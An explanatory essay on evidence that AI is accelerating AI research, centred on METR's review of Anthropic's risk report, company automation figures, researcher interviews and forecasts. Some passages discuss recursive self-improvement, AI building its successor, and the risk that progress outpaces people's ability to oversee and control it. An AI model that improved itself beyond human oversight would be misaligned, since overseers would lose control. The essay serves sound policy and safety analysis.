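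In September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. Six weeks later, METR gave a figure of about 2. The two figures are compatible because 1.5 was a minimum and METR had data from newer models.

METR also measured something different from what Anthropic described in August. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with AI to its speed without AI. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whatever the cause of the change. If progress is now *G* times as fast as before and AI causes a share *a* of the increase, then

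speed-up from AI = *G* / (1 + (1 − *a*)(*G* − 1)).

With *G* = 2 and *a* = 0.8, the speed-up from AI is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR could therefore be right about the doubling even if AI alone contributed less than a factor of 2. With the same share for AI, the other totals that would not have surprised METR, 1.3 and 3, give speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.1. The speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be slightly higher, because AI was already helping with some research in 2024 and 2025.

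The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in the amended filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, read it alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

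In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration under way.

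### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It says that because of the redactions, the public has to trust its judgement much more than would be ideal.

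Publishing the evidence would still have left some questions open. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have drawn different conclusions from the same records, which is a good reason for more people to see them.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within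 weeks, including where it stands under its scaling policy.

His argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It applies less well to evidence about who does the work, such as how often people have to correct an AI agent, because competitors would learn little from that evidence about training a better model.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures of their own. They cover different activities, so they don't combine into one measure of automation.

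| Figure | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Engineers still direct and review the code |
| 8 times (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | Code merged per engineer, compared with 2021 to 2025 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| 76% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Claude's success rate on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | Covers only coding |
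| 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Claude models did the rating |
| Over half (OpenAI, September 2026) | Share of agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person intervened | Does not show what the person contributed |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may write longer programs than a person would, and some of the code may be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company released them days after filing to go public.

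Of Anthropic's coding figures, the success rate on loosely specified tasks is the most relevant to whether skills transfer to new kinds of task. It rose by 50 percentage points in six months, so Claude has become much better at working out what a task requires. But Anthropic may have trained Claude directly on such tasks, in which case the rise may not be evidence of transfer. A person also still chooses the project, even when the request for code is vague.

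In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described an index of research automation that covers more than coding. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. The commentator Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

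Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude's share rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, and would reach 50% in February 2027 on a straight line or in October 2026 on a standard S-curve. Both dates depend on Claude taking over the remaining work about as readily as the work it already leads. Researchers probably hand over work that can be graded first, so the share could rise quickly and then stall when the tasks that need the most judgement remain. Even in work that Claude "leads", the person who sets the goal and approves the results may supply most of the judgement.

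Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that OpenAI's AI research intern needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. If it completed 60% of such tasks, for example, it would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

An intervention could mean supplying a missing password, which requires almost no research judgement, or explaining that the whole approach is wrong, which may require most of the judgement in the project. OpenAI's figure would be much more informative about fully autonomous research if it separated these two kinds of intervention.

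In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that OpenAI's agents are getting better at the company's real research. He interprets OpenAI's data as showing that the agents' time horizon on real research tasks has stayed flat while its models' benchmark scores have risen. This may be because practice at gradable tasks raises test scores but transfers poorly to research.

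A flat horizon could also result from a change in the tasks. As agents improve, staff may give them harder assignments and stop measuring the easy ones, which could hide real progress. Giving old and new models the same set of past research tasks would show which explanation is right.

Naam's reading doesn't contradict METR's assessment, which covers a different company and measures progress on benchmarks. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly specified work. It notes that AECI may overstate progress because it concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, but that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world impact.

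### How productive staff feel

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted by adding emoji reactions, which takes little thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

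Even an honest and careful answer can overstate a gain in productivity. A researcher who used to run one experiment a week and can now run ten may feel ten times as productive, but she previously ran the most promising of the ten. If the other nine are worth a fifth as much on average, her output has risen by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

Her colleagues may also have to wait for chips to run these experiments. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times as much research labour with unchanged R&D compute would make software progress 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast. That is well above METR's estimate of about 2 times, which in the model would take only about 3.5 times as much labour. Either staff overestimate their gains, or higher productivity on their own tasks adds less to a company's research than the model assumes.

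Greenblatt had already questioned a smaller claim, the fourfold speed-up that staff reported with Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he argues that if the claim is true, Anthropic should be indifferent between having AI and having no AI but technical staff who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. He thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

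Greenblatt may also have been too cautious. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. His doubts about self-reports could still be correct, because a company can go twice as fast without every employee being four times as productive.

### Telling transfer from training and human direction

The records are good evidence that Anthropic's research is going faster, and moderately good evidence that AI is a large part of the reason. They are much weaker evidence of how its models acquired the skills that help. A model might plan experiments better because practice at coding carried over, because Anthropic trained it on planning, or because researchers learned to give it better instructions. Any of these would raise the pace of research and the share of work that Claude appears to lead.

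METR's interviews suggest that people still provide much of the direction. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". These interviews and the failed research papers by Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with AI's research judgement lagging behind its engineering. But Opus 4.8 is weaker than the models Anthropic now uses internally.

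To separate transfer from direct training, researchers would need to know how much training a model received in each domain and how much it improved there. METR saw data on both training compute by domain and benchmark results. Suppose one stage of training produced these invented results:

| Domain | Training received (units) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 12 |
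| Planning experiments | 0 | 4 |

The results fit the line

gain = 4 + 0.4 × training.

The model received no training in planning, so its 4-point gain there would be the part that carried over. The usual checks would apply, such as comparing the same model before and after that stage and ruling out gains due only to better formatting. The hardest requirement is a trustworthy test of planning.

To measure what people contribute to AI agents' research, a company could log who chose each task, when someone intervened and what they changed. It could then rerun a random sample of projects without the interventions and have experts compare the results without knowing which projects had human help. If the unaided projects usually failed because the agent pursued a poor idea for too long, people were supplying the research judgement. If they failed because of missing passwords and crashed machines,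 the agents might be closer to fully autonomous research than the number of interventions suggests.

A randomised trial could measure how much each new model speeds up research. When a model is ready for internal use, the company could give it to half of its teams immediately and to the rest a month later, with equal staff and computing power for both groups. It should judge the teams by how much their work improved the next model, because counting experiments or lines of code would repeat the problem with self-reports. To learn where the model's skills came from, the company would need to combine the trial with the training records.

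Anthropic already makes some of the forecasts needed to test predictability. It shared its forecasts of a future model's results with METR but redacted them for the public. After releasing that model, it could publish the forecasts next to the actual scores and mark which tests resembled the training tasks. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic's forecasts are more accurate for skills it trained the model on than for other skills, without learning much about how it trained the model.

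## What researchers expect, and why the same evidence divides them

Company records show that AI research is speeding up, but they do not show how far models' skills will carry over to other tasks, so forecasts also rely on researchers' expectations. Researchers disagree most about whether an AI that excels at coding is already close to excelling at research.

### What researchers told interviewers

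For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about the next five years. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a plain description, which might automate half of their work or more. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four fell in between. All eight thought automation would concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. The optimists came closer to predicting the pace, since by mid-2026 the agents in the shadow evaluations could do all the engineering for a research project. So far, agents have also remained better at coding than at coming up with ideas, as all eight expected.

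A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) published a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview in August or September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom they asked to suggest people with different views. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

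Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers worse, or that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. These counts don't reliably measure opinion across the field, because only 14% of those invited took part and some were invited because they had written about the subject. The interviews are more useful for understanding the participants' reasons.

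Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually takes over research. One company scientist said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). The scientist was assuming that coding skill transfers strongly to research, or at least that companies could easily train any missing skills.

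Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some called the missing ability creativity or research taste. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. A PhD student said this might be hard for models to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few that matter enormously, and models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

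GPT-4.1 learned to predict which of two published ideas had worked better, but this did not require it to recognise exceptional ideas. A researcher at a large technology company said it would be more persuasive if models got better at judging ideas in a field whose papers they had not trained on. That would directly test whether this part of research judgement transfers to other fields.

### Companies and universities

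Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth.

There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of PhD students and described it as an enormous search through the choices that affect a model's performance. The PhD student replied, in effect, that nobody can reliably predict which idea will change a field. Like Clark and his critics, they disagree about how much of research a computer can score.

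Field and colleagues also asked why the two groups differed. A former company researcher said that people inside AI companies had seen one earlier objection after another that "turned out to be false". University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies need to impress investors.

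None of this settles who is right. Company researchers see unreleased models, so their experience is evidence. But much of that experience is of their own programming getting faster, and because AI is strongest at programming, they may overestimate its progress elsewhere.

### Four ways automation could unfold

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. The report describes four possibilities, each with different implications for research judgement:

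| Picture | What happens | What it implies about research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI's boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold | AI acquires it soon enough to keep the acceleration going |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more research, but further progress gets too hard to sustain the acceleration | AI may acquire it, but better judgement is not enough |
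| Amdahl's law | AI automates some activities, and the rest limit the pace | AI may never acquire enough of it |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do | AI may acquire today's version while people move on to new decisions |

Strong transfer would make the Amdahl's law picture less likely. Whether an intelligence explosion followed or progress fizzled out would still depend on the returns to research effort and the supply of computing power.

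Participants also disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Some found it self-evident that it would. Others thought companies would have to gather data and adapt the AI for each new field. Toner and colleagues say much depends on how much data an AI needs to learn a new task, and on whether it can replace slow trial and error with simulation. If it needs a lot of data or time, large effects outside AI companies would come some time after research inside them is automated, which could give governments time to respond.

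### Dates and the assumptions behind them

Published dates differ by decades, partly because they refer to different events. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and later improves itself faster than people can follow. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes two chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI said of the March 2028 target that the company "may totally fail at this goal". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an early 2026 essay that AI that autonomously builds its successor might be only one to two years away.

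In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI with a much broader ability, enough to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

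Two well-known sceptics doubt the current approach to advanced AI more than any particular date. Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that recent gains in coding are weak evidence of progress towards broad superintelligence.

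| Forecaster | Event and date | Assumption about transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (*AI 2027*) | Self-improving AI in 2027 | Little direct transfer needed if faster coding helps people find the missing abilities, as one defender argues |
| Amodei | AI that builds its successor, perhaps in 2027 or early 2028 | Not stated, but he points to AI's progress in coding |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a target) | Not stated |
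| Clark | AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 (at least 60% likely) | Little needed, because most AI research is engineering |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than strong professionals at all desk work, around 2050 | Not stated, but the AI needs skill in every such occupation |
| LeCun | No date | More training of today's language models will not supply what is missing |
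| Marcus | No date | Methods that work for coding may not work elsewhere |

The earliest and latest dates don't necessarily conflict. An AI could run AI research in 2028 and still be worse than good lawyers or managers for many years, especially if skills transfer poorly between fields.

LeCun's own research suggests he thinks the missing ability is planning at several levels of detail. 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes his new model, H-JEPA, as a stack of predictors. The top layer predicts far ahead in broad terms and sets a rough goal, which each layer below makes more precise. Similarly, someone travelling from Beijing to Shanghai first decides to take the train, then works out how to reach the station, and only later thinks about individual footsteps. A system that plans every small step on one level accumulates errors as the plan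 gets longer.

If long research projects require this kind of design, more practice on coding tasks may not be enough. But language-model agents have kept completing longer tasks without such a design, and they could help people build and test new ones. Transformer also observes that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Marcus objects that this figure requires success only half the time, covers only software tasks, and may depend heavily on tools that run and check code. These are good reasons not to treat the time horizon as a measure of general ability, but they leave open whether skills carry over to other tasks, which we can't determine from this graph.

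### Why new results change few minds

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to settle the dispute in advance with evidence, because each side can explain contrary results. When a model fails at a seemingly simple task, such as using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools. When AI automates another part of research, someone who expects slow progress can reply that this part was unusually easy to specify and check. Ryan Greenblatt, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project co-wrote the report, so the conclusion does not come only from sceptics of fast progress.

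Jang compares the dispute with a problem in nineteenth-century astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Both proposals were reasonable, and nobody could tell beforehand which was correct.

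Today's results create the same difficulty. AI is improving rapidly at gradable work and still does poor open-ended research. This is what anyone would expect if research judgement will emerge a year or two after engineering skill, and also if current training cannot produce it. Suppose an optimist thinks there is an 80% chance that the delay is short, and a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance. Both should revise their views using the rule

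new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the delay is short) / (chance of the result if the obstacle is lasting).

Suppose today's mixed results were 80% likely if the delay is short and 90% likely if the obstacle is lasting. The optimist's odds of a short delay would barely change, falling from 4:1 to about 3.6:1. A later test could be far more informative. For example, the chance that, within two more generations of models, AI produces research papers that experts accept might be 80% if the delay is short but only 10% if the obstacle is lasting.

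| Evidence so far | Optimist's chance of a short delay | Sceptic's chance of a short delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Today's mixed results | 78% | 18% |
| Today's results, then accepted papers | 97% | 64% |
| Today's results, then continued rejections | 44% | 5% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that the two sides could disagree now without being stubborn and still learn from a better test. But if the delay is short, the better evidence may come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They warn that AI may make little progress on strategy, the top step, until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from each of the lower steps to the next.

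### How each side reads the latest results

People who already expected fast progress took METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled as confirmation. thezvi puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. Wildeford stresses that outsiders cannot see the acceleration from public models alone.

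Sceptics question both the measurement and its source. Salvaggio points to METR's close ties to the industry, the redactions, and Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing. According to Infobae, METR itself cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look greater than it was.

Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that agents at OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Anthropic has published less detail, so he uses little of its data and can't show that METR is wrong about that company.

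Even a real doubling need not start a runaway process. In his earlier essay, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a smaller factor, about 1.7 (15% divided by 9%), although they thought the 9% was probably too high. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

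The two rejected papers by Claude Opus 4.8 also fit both views. Someone who expects a short delay can point out that the agents did all the engineering, that newer models are stronger, and that companies have only begun to train models on research decisions. Someone who expects a lasting obstacle can reply that the agents had time and money left but didn't return to ideas they had abandoned, and that a rival company's model made most of the same mistakes.

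### Acting before the dispute is settled

Transparency attracted the most interest at the Georgetown workshop, because the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest this could get worse. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep for internal use models that can greatly accelerate AI research.

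Toner and colleagues suggest asking companies how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and how much to those designed mainly by people. The split would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research taste. It would also be harder to inflate than a staff survey, since each experiment uses chips that the company could have used for something else.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not the ability to choose ideas, and reveal little about whether people can still oversee the work. They recommend combining measures because each has weaknesses. For example, it would be concerning if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions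 while finding more defects in its work. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals.

Some people with government experience told the workshop that companies already share useful information informally, and warned that strict reporting laws might lead them to have lawyers approve every disclosure. Another option is to let outsiders work inside the companies. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces, argues that reviewers with more access can understand the situation better and are better placed to warn others.

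A second proposal is to agree on warning signs, or "red lines", that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Agreeing in advance would make it harder for either side to explain the evidence away later. Field and colleagues' participants were split. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. Another warned that red lines could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

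Anthropic's threshold illustrates the first problem because it depends on how much of an acceleration AI caused, which METR could estimate only subjectively. A threshold tied to full automation would be easier to recognise but might be reached too late. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

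Others want companies to slow down without waiting for a threshold. Amodei called for this in September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. If AI is only a year or two from having research judgement, a slowdown would give safety measures more time to catch up while people still direct the work. If AI will lack that judgement for much longer, a slowdown would delay AI's benefits and do less to prevent a takeoff, although it could still reduce other risks.

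The argument for waiting is that stronger evidence would help governments avoid the wrong rules. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that automated AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case an early ban would do harm. The researcher preferred rules that could change as people learned more. Jang objects that decisive evidence may arrive only after the time to prepare has passed.

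Some preparations would be useful whichever side is right. Toner and colleagues suggest stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and preparation for upheaval in the job market.
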